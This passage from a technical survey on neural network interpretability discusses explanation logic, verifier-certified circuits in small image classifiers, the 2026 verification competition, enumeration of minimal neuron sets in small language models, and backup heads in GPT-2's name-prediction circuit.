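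A single test shows whether a feature is necessary. It lets that feature vary while holding all the others fixed, and the feature is necessary if the class can change. The same kind of test, applied to a group of features, shows whether some explanation uses none of them. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, discusses a published decision tree for diagnosing meningococcal meningitis. The tree predicts the disease for anyone over five who lives in a rural area, whatever their symptoms. Letting all the symptoms vary at once exposes this flaw, because the diagnosis for these patients stays the same.

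Relevance is harder to test. To prove that a feature is relevant, it is enough to find one set that settles the decision with the feature but not without it, because every abductive explanation inside that set must contain the feature. In the decision list, {1, 2} settles the decision and {2} does not, so feature 1 is relevant.

Proving that a feature is irrelevant requires showing that no minimal set contains it. For feature 4 in the decision list, four test results are enough. The sets {1, 4, 5} and {2, 4, 5} fail, so all their subsets fail too. The sets {3} and {1, 2} pass, so any set that contains one of them still passes without feature 4. Every set containing feature 4 falls into one of these two groups, so none of them is minimal.

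Huang and colleagues apply this idea to monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class. In their search, which resembles MARCO's, a solver proposes sets that contain the feature being tested, and each result rules out other sets. The search stops as soon as one set proves the feature relevant, which may be long before a complete list would be finished.

By the duality, a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, so an auditor can search whichever family is easier, often the contrastive one. Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding one contrastive explanation can take only logarithmically many solver calls, whereas every known method for finding an abductive one needs linearly many in the worst case. For a single decision tree, an auditor can list all the contrastive explanations in polynomial time, which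 makes it easy to decide whether a feature appears in any of them. For neural networks and large tree ensembles, Marques-Silva reports that deciding this is Σp2-hard, so it can be harder than any single verifier query.

The equivalence also means that an irrelevant feature appears in no minimal reason for the decision and in no minimal way to change it. But this result applies only to the input being explained and the allowed changes, so the same feature may matter for another applicant.

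### Releasing a feature and releasing a component

The test on input features is monotone for any classifier, because holding a feature fixed only adds a constraint. It stays monotone under a distance limit or any other restriction on whole inputs, because the restriction does not depend on which features are held fixed.

Many combinations of feature values never occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that allowing them all, by ignoring the relationships between features, can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. Bassan and colleagues give a small example in which a network acts twice and its third input cannot change in between. Fixing that input at the first step determines both actions. Explaining each step separately, without this constraint, fixes the input twice. For input features, adding such constraints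 to the background leaves the test monotone.

A test that ablates internal components is not guaranteed to be monotone, because ablation replaces one constraint with another. Letting each released component take any value in its own interval, as in the last version of the XOR test, restores the guarantee but allows activity that no input could produce. Another way to copy the input-feature test is to consider only complete patterns of activity from real inputs, and to require the held components to match their original values. This test is also monotone, but it removes nothing from the network. It shows whether the held components' activity is enough to predict the behavior, but they might predict it without causing it. Patching tests whether the components can produce the behavior, because it combines their activity with values from other runs, but it is not guaranteed to be monotone.

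## A digit classifier with circuits certified by a verifier

A verifier can also test sets of internal components. Hadad and colleagues used one to find circuits in four small image networks. Each circuit has a proof that covers every image in a region instead of a few examples. They then used the duality to look for the smallest circuits in one of the networks, a classifier of handwritten digits.

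The digit classifier, trained on the MNIST dataset, has 10,479 parameters and three layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons. Its components are the neurons, which Hadad and colleagues count as 31 in one place and 34 in another. The layer widths add up to 34, and the percentages in their overlap analysis also imply 34. This count includes the ten output neurons, one for each digit.

The other three networks are convolutional, and their components are filters. One recognizes everyday objects (CIFAR-10, 72 filters), another recognizes German traffic signs (GTSRB, 48 filters), and the third helps control a taxiing aircraft from camera images (TaxiNet, 8 filters).

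### How a verifier compares a circuit with its network

A verifier searches a region for an input that produces an unacceptable output, or proves that there is none. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that the leading verifiers start with bound propagation, which computes a range for each output that is certain to contain its true values but may be too wide. In the paper's example, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and a network adds x1 + x2 to x1 − x2, giving 2x1, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only a range for each quantity finds that x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2, and concludes that the result lies between −4 and 4. Better methods bound each quantity by linear functions of the inputs, so that x2 cancels.

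If the range still contains unacceptable values, the verifier splits the problem into cases, for example one where a ReLU's input is negative and one where it is positive, and computes new bounds for each. This is called branch-and-bound. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so the verifier may reach its time limit without an answer.

Verifiers normally check one network, but testing a circuit means comparing two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join copies of the network into a larger one, which they call a siamese encoding, and use it for three tests. In each test on the digit classifier, x is an image from the dataset, and a region contains every image in which no pixel differs from the same pixel in x by more than a chosen radius. The tolerance δ is the largest acceptable gap in the score that the network gives the right digit.

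The input-robustness test sets every removed neuron to zero and checks that the circuit's scores stay within δ of the full network's on every image in the region. The joined network feeds the same image to a complete copy of the network and to a copy reduced to the circuit. The verifier searches for an image on which their scores differ by more than δ.

The patching-robustness test keeps the circuit's input fixed at x and varies the values of the removed neurons instead. The first copy runs on an image z from the region, and extra connections carry its values for the removed neurons into the second copy, which runs on x. The verifier searches for a z that moves the second copy's score more than δ away from the full network's score on x.

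The third test combines the first two and needs three copies of the network. The full network and the circuit both run on z, while another full copy runs on a separate image z′ and supplies the values of the removed neurons. The circuit passes if |C(z, z′) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in one region and every z′ in another, where C(z, z′) is the circuit's score and G(z) is the full network's.

Feeding the same image to two copies helps the verifier find tight bounds. For example, if the circuit were the whole network and a score ranged from 3 to 7 over the region, separate ranges for the two copies would allow a gap of 4, although the true gap is always zero. Linear bounds in terms of the shared input can cancel much of what the copies have in common. But the bounds on each ReLU can add some slack, which tends to grow with the region.

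### Certified and sampled circuits

Hadad and colleagues first compared two versions of greedy deletion under the input-robustness test. The sampled version removes a component if the outputs stay within the tolerance on three images of the same class. The certified version removes it only if the verifier α,β-CROWN proves that the outputs stay within the tolerance over the regions around those images. The researchers ran both versions on at least 100 batches per network and then used the verifier to check the sampled circuits over the same regions.

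| Network | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: pass over the region | Sampled: seconds | Certified: size | Certified: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 | 15.8 | 612 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 6.8 | 180 |

All the certified circuits pass throughout the region because of how the search works. The results for the sampled MNIST circuits are more informative. About four in five fail, although the certified circuits are only about three neurons larger. The percentages exclude the 1 to 5 percent of sampled circuits on which the verifier ran out of time. Three images are also very few, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap a search that uses less compute could close by trying many altered images.

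The failure rate depends on how strict the test is. For MNIST, the table uses a radius of 0.01 and a tolerance of 2. In another version of the test, the correct digit only had to keep half its original lead over the runner-up. Under that version, 73 percent of the sampled circuits passed, with an average of 5.2 neurons, while the certified circuits averaged 12.0.

The results also depend on the radius. With the original test and a radius of 0.005, 46 percent of the sampled MNIST circuits passed, and the certified circuits averaged 14.5 neurons. At a radius of 0.05, no sampled circuit passed, and the average size of the certified circuits rose to 28.8 neurons.

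At least part of that last increase comes from the verifier's limits. The test depends only on the score for the right digit, so the other nine output neurons cannot affect it, and at most 25 neurons can matter. The circuits averaged 28.8 neurons, so the search kept nearly four irrelevant neurons per circuit. The search took about 1,700 seconds, or 50 seconds per neuron, while Hadad and colleagues limited each branch-and-bound search to 45 seconds. Many of the tests probably ran out of time, and the search keeps a neuron whenever the verifier cannot finish a proof.

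Other additions may have a real function. For a CIFAR-10 image of a bird, the certified search kept a first-layer filter that the sampled search removed. Of the filters kept in that layer, only this one responded strongly and positively to the lower part of the image, where much of the alteration was. Hadad and colleagues suggest that it may help stabilize the signal there, but this is a single example.

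### Patching with values from nearby images

In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues ran greedy deletion with the patching-robustness test and compared the results with circuits found by zero and mean ablation. Depending on the network, 38 to 58 percent of the zero-ablation circuits and 33 to 63 percent of the mean-ablation circuits passed the verifier's test. These figures again leave out timeouts, which affected 31 percent of the checks on CIFAR-10. Finding a circuit by ablation took well under a second, while finding a certified one took from 176 seconds on TaxiNet to 5,409 on CIFAR-10.

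On MNIST, with a tolerance of 0.5, the size of the certified circuits depended heavily on the radius:

| Radius | Zero-ablation circuits that pass | Certified size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 87.0% | 11.3 |
| 0.009 | 65.9% | 16.8 |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 17.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 23.2 |

The zero-ablation circuits had about 20 neurons at every radius, so the certified circuits were smaller at the three smaller radii. Although the certified test sounds stricter, its replacement values come from images almost identical to x, so a removed neuron keeps nearly its normal value. At a radius of zero it would keep exactly that value, and even the empty circuit would pass.

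The test therefore measures something different from ablation. A circuit certified at a small radius contains neurons whose small fluctuations matter. It may leave out a neuron that the behavior depends on because that neuron's value barely changes within the region. Testing whether a circuit can produce the behavior without the rest of the network would require replacement values from much more varied images, which would make verification harder.

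### Searching for a smallest circuit

Greedy deletion returns one circuit and does not show whether a smaller one exists. To find out, Hadad and colleagues use the hitting-set procedure from the XOR section, which they call Algorithm 2. Its full steps are:

1. Remove each component on its own from the full network, and record the removals that stop the behavior.
2. Compute a smallest hitting set of the recorded correction sets, using a MaxSAT solver.
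3. Test this hitting set as a circuit, and return it if it passes.
4. Otherwise, repeat with removals of two components, then three, up to a chosen limit. Skip any removal that contains a known correction set.

The four-component circuit from the MARCO section requires A1, A2 and at least one of A3 and A4. The first round finds the correction sets {A1} and {A2}. Their smallest hitting set is {A1, A2}, which fails. In the second round, {A3, A4} is the only pair left to test, and it is also a correction set. A smallest hitting set of all three correction sets is {A1, A2, A3}, which passes. The search takes seven tests.

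The failed hitting set in the first round still gives a lower bound on circuit size. Under a monotone test, every circuit must hit all the correction sets found so far, so no circuit can be smaller than this hitting set, which means every circuit has at least two components. When a hitting set passes, its size equals the lower bound for that round, so it must be a smallest circuit.

Hadad and colleagues ran Algorithm 2 separately on each of 50 MNIST images, testing removals of up to three neurons. They used the combined test with a tolerance of 2 and a radius of 0.01 for the input and 0.012 for the replacement values. The 34 neurons form 6,579 sets of one to three. Even though the algorithm skipped some sets, it ran thousands of tests per image. They limited each test to 30 seconds and ran 14 at a time. If every set needed a test and every test reached the limit, one image would take nearly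 four hours.

Some of this work was unnecessary because nine of the output neurons cannot affect the score being tested. Leaving them out of the search reduces the number of sets from 6,579 to 2,625.

No circuit found by greedy deletion was smaller than the hitting set for the same image. In some runs the two were the same size, and some hitting sets also passed the test, though Hadad and colleagues do not give a count in the text. They excluded one case in which the search returned an empty circuit because the test passed with every neuron removed. The duality requires the behavior to fail when every component is removed, and this condition is less likely to hold when the patching radius is small.

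To prove that a passing hitting set is a smallest circuit, the test must also be monotone. The patching region contains the input region here, as Hadad and colleagues' proof of monotonicity requires. However, the closure condition from the XOR section is very unlikely to hold, because the 13 neurons in the first layer determine all the later ones. The hitting sets that passed are still certified as sufficient, but the proof that they are the smallest does not apply.

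The agreement between greedy deletion and the hitting sets does not prove that the circuit is as small as possible. On the XOR network, both methods return five components, although one is enough.

Timeouts can also affect the lower bound. If the verifier times out, we don't know whether the removal stops the behavior. Counting that removal as a correction set could make the smallest hitting set too large and the bound invalid. Ignoring it would keep the bound valid but might weaken it. Hadad and colleagues do not specify which they did.

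### What MARCO would change

Algorithm 2 looks for one smallest circuit and does not list all the minimal ones. It lists only correction sets of at most three neurons. The experiment therefore does not show whether the digit classifier has one minimal circuit per image or hundreds.

MARCO could use the same verifier. If the test were monotone, MARCO would list every minimal circuit and every minimal correction set. With 34 neurons, it would need at most 35 tests per circuit and one per correction set. An image with 100 minimal circuits and 3,000 minimal correction sets would therefore take at most 6,500 tests, slightly fewer than the number of sets of up to three neurons.

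MARCO would also need less computation to find large correction sets, because it can find one of any size without first testing all the smaller removals. Algorithm 2 would have to check up to 46,376 more sets to include removals of four neurons. The correction sets MARCO finds during its search still give a lower bound on circuit size.

MARCO's main drawback is that it is harder to run in parallel. The tests in each round of Algorithm 2 are independent, so 14 workers finish almost 14 times as fast as one, but when MARCO shrinks a seed, each test depends on the previous result. Greedy deletion took about ten minutes per MNIST circuit, so finding 100 circuits one after another at that speed would take about 17 hours. Several workers could shrink different seeds at the same time, although some might find the same circuit.

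A researcher who wants only a smallest circuit could combine the two methods. When a hitting set fails, MARCO's growing step can use it to find a new correction set in fewer than 34 tests. The search can then compute a new hitting set without trying every removal of the next size.

MARCO would also need a rule for timeouts. If the verifier times out on a set, MARCO should exclude only that set, not its supersets or subsets, and report it as undecided. The final list would then be complete except for circuits and correction sets that depend on the undecided sets.

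### How far verifiers reach in 2026

Applying Algorithm 2 to a language model would require far more tests. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 487,344 sets of three. With the same 30-second limit and 14 workers, testing them all would take up to 12 days. Its roughly 32,500 edges form about 5.7 trillion sets of three, which would take up to 390,000 years to test.

Even a single test on GPT-2 small is far beyond the transformer tests in the field's annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN came first again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The verifier that Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe developed in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with 3,108.

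The competition's transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three. Each has three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and more than 1,600 times as many parameters. The benchmark's designers deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow, and replaced the standard layer normalization with a simpler operation. Each pixel can change by at most 1/255, and the time limit is 100 seconds. The competition's totals imply that α,β-CROWN proved at least 117 of the 200 properties. The designers had already removed properties that were easy to prove or disprove, so this figure understates what the verifier can do on such networks.

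A network's operations, as well as its number of parameters, affect how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 problems on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small. It consists mainly of linear operations and ReLUs. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the difficulty of transformers to attention, which multiplies computed values together and applies softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. Both operations are hard to bound tightly. The paper calls transformer verification underexplored and suggests that an existing bound on these products may be too loose for real-world models.

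The competition's language benchmark avoids the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier then checks a small classifier that takes 30 numbers as input and has 128 hidden neurons. Each region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. A proof for GPT-2's name-prediction circuit would have to cover the transformer.

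Memory also limits verifiers, and joining copies of a network makes the problem larger. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes of graphics memory to compute bounds for a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Splitting the weights and the bound calculations between two processors halved the peak memory but made the bounds much looser on deeper networks.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and another verifier, NeuralSAT, gave 94. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs, which would let a separate program check each certificate, as a long-term goal.

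Other developments make circuit certification easier to attempt. In 2026 the competition introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of its standard format that can describe properties involving several networks, so a researcher could use it to state the relation between a circuit and its model directly. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 preprint on verifying large GPT models. Researchers still test language-model circuits on sampled prompts.

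## Twelve neurons in language models: testing all 4,096 subsets

If a network has few enough components, a researcher can test every subset without a solver or a verifier. The complete results show which sets are minimal, even when the test is not monotone. Researchers have done this for very small networks trained on logic problems and for small groups of neurons in language models.

### All the circuits in a network trained on XOR

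In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behavior determines a unique circuit, and whether that circuit has a unique interpretation. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Its 18 connections form 262,144 subsets. They ran each possible circuit as a separate network, deleting all neurons and connections outside it, and called it perfect if it made no errors on the validation data. They found 85 perfect circuits.

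They then tried to read each circuit as a combination of logic gates, one per neuron, that agreed with the neurons' actual outputs. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such interpretations, an average of about 536 each. One reason there are so many is that a neuron's output can take many values, which can be divided into 0s and 1s in different ways. In a second XOR network, one neuron's output is lowest when both inputs are 1, highest when both are 0, and in between otherwise. The neuron computes NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) if the dividing line lies below the middle values, and NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0) if it lies above them. Either reading can be part of a consistent interpretation of the circuit, which has 24 interpretations in all.

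The count of 85 includes perfect circuits of every size, so the number of minimal ones may be much lower. For example, a single minimal circuit would give 64 perfect circuits if six other connections made no difference. The six-node XOR network had 16 passing sets, but only five were minimal.

When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. These counts are lower bounds because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the components. No network had exactly one interpretation. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports that larger hidden layers lead to more equivalent circuits, and that training methods that encourage sparsity are only weakly associated with uniqueness.

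Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate all its circuits, but they could for its last few layers, which have three neurons each and a single output. These layers alone had 3,209 perfect circuits.

### Choosing twelve neurons

Nobody can test every subset of a language model's neurons, but testing every subset of a small group is easy, and researchers often present such groups as evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives one example. The language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". With a group of 18 neurons removed, it answers "Simba" and gives "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

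The experiment shows that the group matters, but a smaller or completely different group might have the same effect. Ömer Tekin Yavuz investigated this possibility in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. The neurons belong to the feed-forward blocks, the layers that process each word position separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives some support for using neurons as components. In it, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break up the model's activity into simpler parts.

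Yavuz chose the 12 neurons in three steps:

1. Estimate each neuron's effect on the answer from a gradient.
2. Measure the actual effect of changing single neurons. The first study did this for every neuron in two layers, and the second for the 300 neurons with the largest estimates.
3. Take the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect, so that a neuron with a weak effect on its own still has a chance of selection.

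The study changed the neurons only at the last position of the prompt, in four ways: zero ablation, mean ablation, resampling from a different prompt, and patching from one deliberately chosen prompt.

The measure of success is the margin, m = logit(c) − logit(w), where c is the correct answer, w is a specific wrong one, and a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next word. If m₀ is the margin in the unchanged model and m(S) is the margin after changing the neurons in S, the effect of S is Δ(S) = m₀ − m(S). The answer flips when Δ(S) is greater than m₀, because w then has a higher logit than c.

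A set is effective if Δ(S) exceeds a chosen cutoff, which sets how much the behavior must weaken. An effective set is a correction set, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it is effective. A pilot version checked only that the set stopped being effective when any single neuron was left out of it, and Yavuz then corrected the definition. The five-node circuit in the XOR network met only the pilot's weaker standard.

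### Hundreds of minimal sets in a nearly constant signal

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effects were almost perfectly additive, since the sum of the single-neuron effects explained 99 percent of the variation among the subsets and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably.

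Yavuz first counted a set as effective if it removed at least half the margin. No set did, since even the whole group removed only 27 percent. Lowering the cutoff to half the whole group's effect gave between 15 and 306 minimal sets per question. Eight of the ten questions had at least one pair of minimal sets with no neuron in common. At both cutoffs, the model still preferred the correct option.

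The results also held for other prompts. When Yavuz rephrased the questions, the subsets ranked in almost the same order. On ten new questions, the group lowered the margin by 24 percent.

But replacing the 12 neurons' outputs with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by at most about 1 percent. A typical output has a magnitude of about 2.5 and differs by only about 0.12 from its average on the other questions, so zero ablation removes a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on. The study found no evidence that this signal contains anything about Paris or any other city. The minimal sets are therefore different ways of removing enough of this signal, and they don't show how the model finds the right capital.

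Yavuz calls this comparison a content-matched control because the replacement values come from other inputs of the same kind. It shows whether the selected neurons' effect depends on the particular question, while a comparison with random neurons shows only that the selected ones matter more than most neurons.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used a similar control on an attention head in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying the head's activity from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.21. Copying the activity from another subtraction prompt instead raised the log-probability of that prompt's answer by 1.34. The effect was therefore not specific to addition and doesn't show that the head carries an instruction to add.

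*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing every finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. It notes that standard methods can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialized networks. For the capital questions, the alternative hypothesis is that the neurons supply a constant, and the content-matched control supports that hypothesis.

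### Changing the answer from Scar to Simba

The second study used questions that require two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba, called the bridge, and then recall that Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions, or chains, and tested three models. The models could recall nearly all the individual facts but combined them correctly in only 11 or 12 chains. Yavuz kept the chains that a model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1.

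For each chain, the patched values came from a question about the first fact alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" A flip means the model ranks the bridge above the correct answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chains flipped by patching the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Chains flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
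| Chains where the generated answer then starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Size of the smallest flipping set in each flipped chain | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Flipped chains with two flipping sets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |

No flip required patching all 12 neurons. The smallest flipping set for the Lion King chain had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. The effect grew smoothly with the number of neurons patched.

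The content-matched control gave a different result here. Patching the neurons with values from an unrelated chain lowered the margin by 85 to 92 percent at the median, depending on the model. Values from the matching first question lowered it by 152 to 189 percent, enough to flip the answer. So roughly half of the effect is general disruption that doesn't require information about the right bridge.

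The neurons are still specific to their chain. When Yavuz patched the same neurons on a different chain, using that chain's own first question, the margin fell by only 9 to 18 percent.

If two flipping sets have no neuron in common, neither is necessary, because patching either one flips the answer while the other keeps its normal values. If every two flipping sets share a neuron, keeping any one of these sets at its normal values preserves the answer, whichever of the rest of the 12 neurons are patched.

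Numerical noise makes the classification of sets close to the cutoff uncertain. The second study stored numbers at low precision to save memory, and the largest difference between repeated measurements of the same set ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Exact ties were common, and no longer counting them as flips reduced the number of Qwen3-1.7B chains with disjoint flipping sets from four to three.

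Yavuz identified these disjoint sets from margins and did not check them by having the models generate answers. In a separate check on the Lion King chain, four flipping sets of four neurons each made Qwen3-1.7B write "Simba", but these sets had two neurons in common, so they were not disjoint.

Disjoint flipping sets were more common when the model's answer had a smaller margin. Across the three models, 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4 had them, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B and describes this analysis as exploratory.

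### Why additive effects give so many minimal sets

A simple calculation explains much of this pattern. Suppose five neurons, A to E, lower the margin by 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, and their effects add up exactly. A set flips the answer if its total exceeds the original margin.

| Original margin | Minimal flipping sets | Do any two share no neuron? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | {A}, {B}, {C, D}, {C, E}, {D, E} | Yes |
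| 5 | {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C, D}, {B, C, E}, {B, D, E} | Yes, for example {A, C} and {B, D, E} |
| 8 | {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D, E} | No |
| 11 | {A, B, C, D, E} | No |

The number of minimal sets varies from one to six, even though the neurons and their effects are the same in every row. At a margin of 5, five numbers and a cutoff determine all six sets and describe them more briefly and informatively than the list does.

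If twelve neurons have equal effects and any six are just enough to pass the cutoff, there are 924 minimal sets, the most possible with twelve components. These sets form 462 pairs in which the two sets share no neurons, even though all twelve neurons contribute equally.

The example also shows why a small margin makes disjoint sets more likely. Two disjoint sets can both flip the answer only if each has an effect greater than the margin. If the effects are additive and none is negative, the whole group must have a total effect of more than twice the margin. A smaller margin makes this condition easier to meet, so the link between disjoint sets and low confidence doesn't show that a model has more mechanisms when it is unsure.

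By the same reasoning, two disjoint sets cannot both exceed half the group's total effect. The capital-city study used half the total as its cutoff, so the sets in its disjoint pairs probably pass only narrowly, because of small departures from additivity or neurons whose removal slightly raises the margin.

In the second study, the effects were less exactly additive. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84 to 90 percent of the variation, depending on the model, but the actual effects averaged only about 80 percent of that sum.

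This difference matters for some of the disjoint sets. The whole group's median effect was 1.89 times the margin in Llama-3.2-1B and 1.82 times in Gemma-3-1B, so it exceeded twice the margin in at most five chains per model. But seven chains in each model had disjoint flipping sets. In at least two chains per model, therefore, exact additivity cannot explain the disjoint sets. Either the two sets partly duplicate each other's effect, or other neurons in the group counteract them.

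### Separate mechanisms or ways of reaching a total

Six neurons in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, show how partial substitution works. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They tested all 64 subsets on 100 prompts. For each subset, they kept its neurons and set the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers to zero, except for four that are active on many kinds of prompt. This tests whether the subset is sufficient when the attention heads and all the other layers stay in place.

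The researchers measured how far the next-word probabilities diverged from the original ones:

| Neurons kept | Divergence |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 4.56 |
| The strongest neuron, in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| That neuron and one in layer 5 | 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Any five of the six | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

Removing any one neuron, even the strongest, makes almost no difference. If the test accepts a divergence of up to 0.5, the pair of neurons in layers 5 and 12 is a minimal sufficient set, and so is the strongest neuron paired with any one of four other neurons. At least two of these four pairs share no neuron with the pair from layers 5 and 12. If the test accepts up to 0.7, the strongest neuron is sufficient by itself.

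Shilov and colleagues describe this as "redundant voting", with unequal votes that can partly replace one another. Calling each pair a separate mechanism would be misleading, because all six neurons support the same kind of word and which pairs pass depends on the cutoff. Other groups work differently. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

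Interactions can help distinguish these cases. Yavuz measured the interaction of two neurons i and j as I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j}). If the neurons contribute independently to a total, I is zero. If they are the two branches of an OR gate, I equals the whole effect. In the second study, only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above a threshold set to allow for noise.

Together with the smooth growth in the effect, this suggests that most of the minimal sets in the second study are combinations of neurons whose effects add up to the required total. Some chains could still contain separate mechanisms, especially those where disjoint sets seem to duplicate each other's effect. Repeating the count at several cutoffs, as with the ADDER gates, would help distinguish these cases.

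Two disjoint sets would also be better candidates for separate mechanisms if their neurons represented different concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

### Neurons outside the group

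Yavuz's study selected neurons by their individual effects in the intact model, whether measured or estimated. Gong and colleagues proved that a dormant backup has no effect in such measurements, so one would probably not be among the 12. The study may have found few interactions partly because it chose neurons this way. Gong and colleagues' method, which removes the selected components and then remeasures the rest, could find such backups.

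The list of minimal sets is also complete only for the chosen group. The sets already found would stay minimal if the group grew, because a set's minimality depends only on its own smaller subsets. But a larger group could contain a smaller flipping set than any found, or one that shares no neurons with the others. The nine high-margin chains without disjoint flipping sets might therefore have some when neurons outside the 12 are included.

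A group of 18 neurons, like the one in the Lion King demonstration, has 262,144 subsets to test. MARCO could skip some of them if the test is monotone, but it saves little when many neurons have similar effects. If any six of 12 neurons are enough, a complete list needs at least 1,716 tests, one for each of the 924 minimal sets and one for each of the 792 largest sets that fail. Testing all 4,096 subsets takes less than two and a half times as many.

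## Name prediction in GPT-2: twenty circuits with almost nothing in common

Researchers call the name-prediction task from the first section indirect object identification. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the missing word "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Each prompt names two people and then repeats one, and the right answer is the other. The prompts follow two templates, ABBA and BABA, which give the order of the names, with A as the answer and B as the repeated name. The answer is the first name in ABBA prompts, such as the one above, and the second in BABA prompts, such as "John and Mary went to the store; John gave a drink to".

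Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out a circuit for this task largely by hand. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have the opposite effect and lower the right name's score. (The first number is the head's layer and the second its position in that layer.)

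### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, the model's margin for the right name fell by only 5 percent. Gong and colleagues illustrate why with head 10.6, one of the backups. In the intact model, this head already attends to the right name but adds only 0.07 to the margin. After the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen head adds 0.01.

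Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and backups produce only part of it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later head's contribution changed when the name movers were removed, as a share of the total change. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39 percent. These heads attend to a name that earlier heads have already promoted and lower its score. Without the name movers, the name is promoted less, so these heads lower its score by less.

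*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for self-repair in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text from the training data of Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers showed it, but the repair was incomplete. The same was true in models of other sizes and families.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives an example of how the backups researchers find depend on which components they remove. In the language model Mistral, two neurons are central to true-or-false verdicts. Ablating only one of them never brings a particular later neuron into use, however strong the ablation.

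### A search that penalizes overlap

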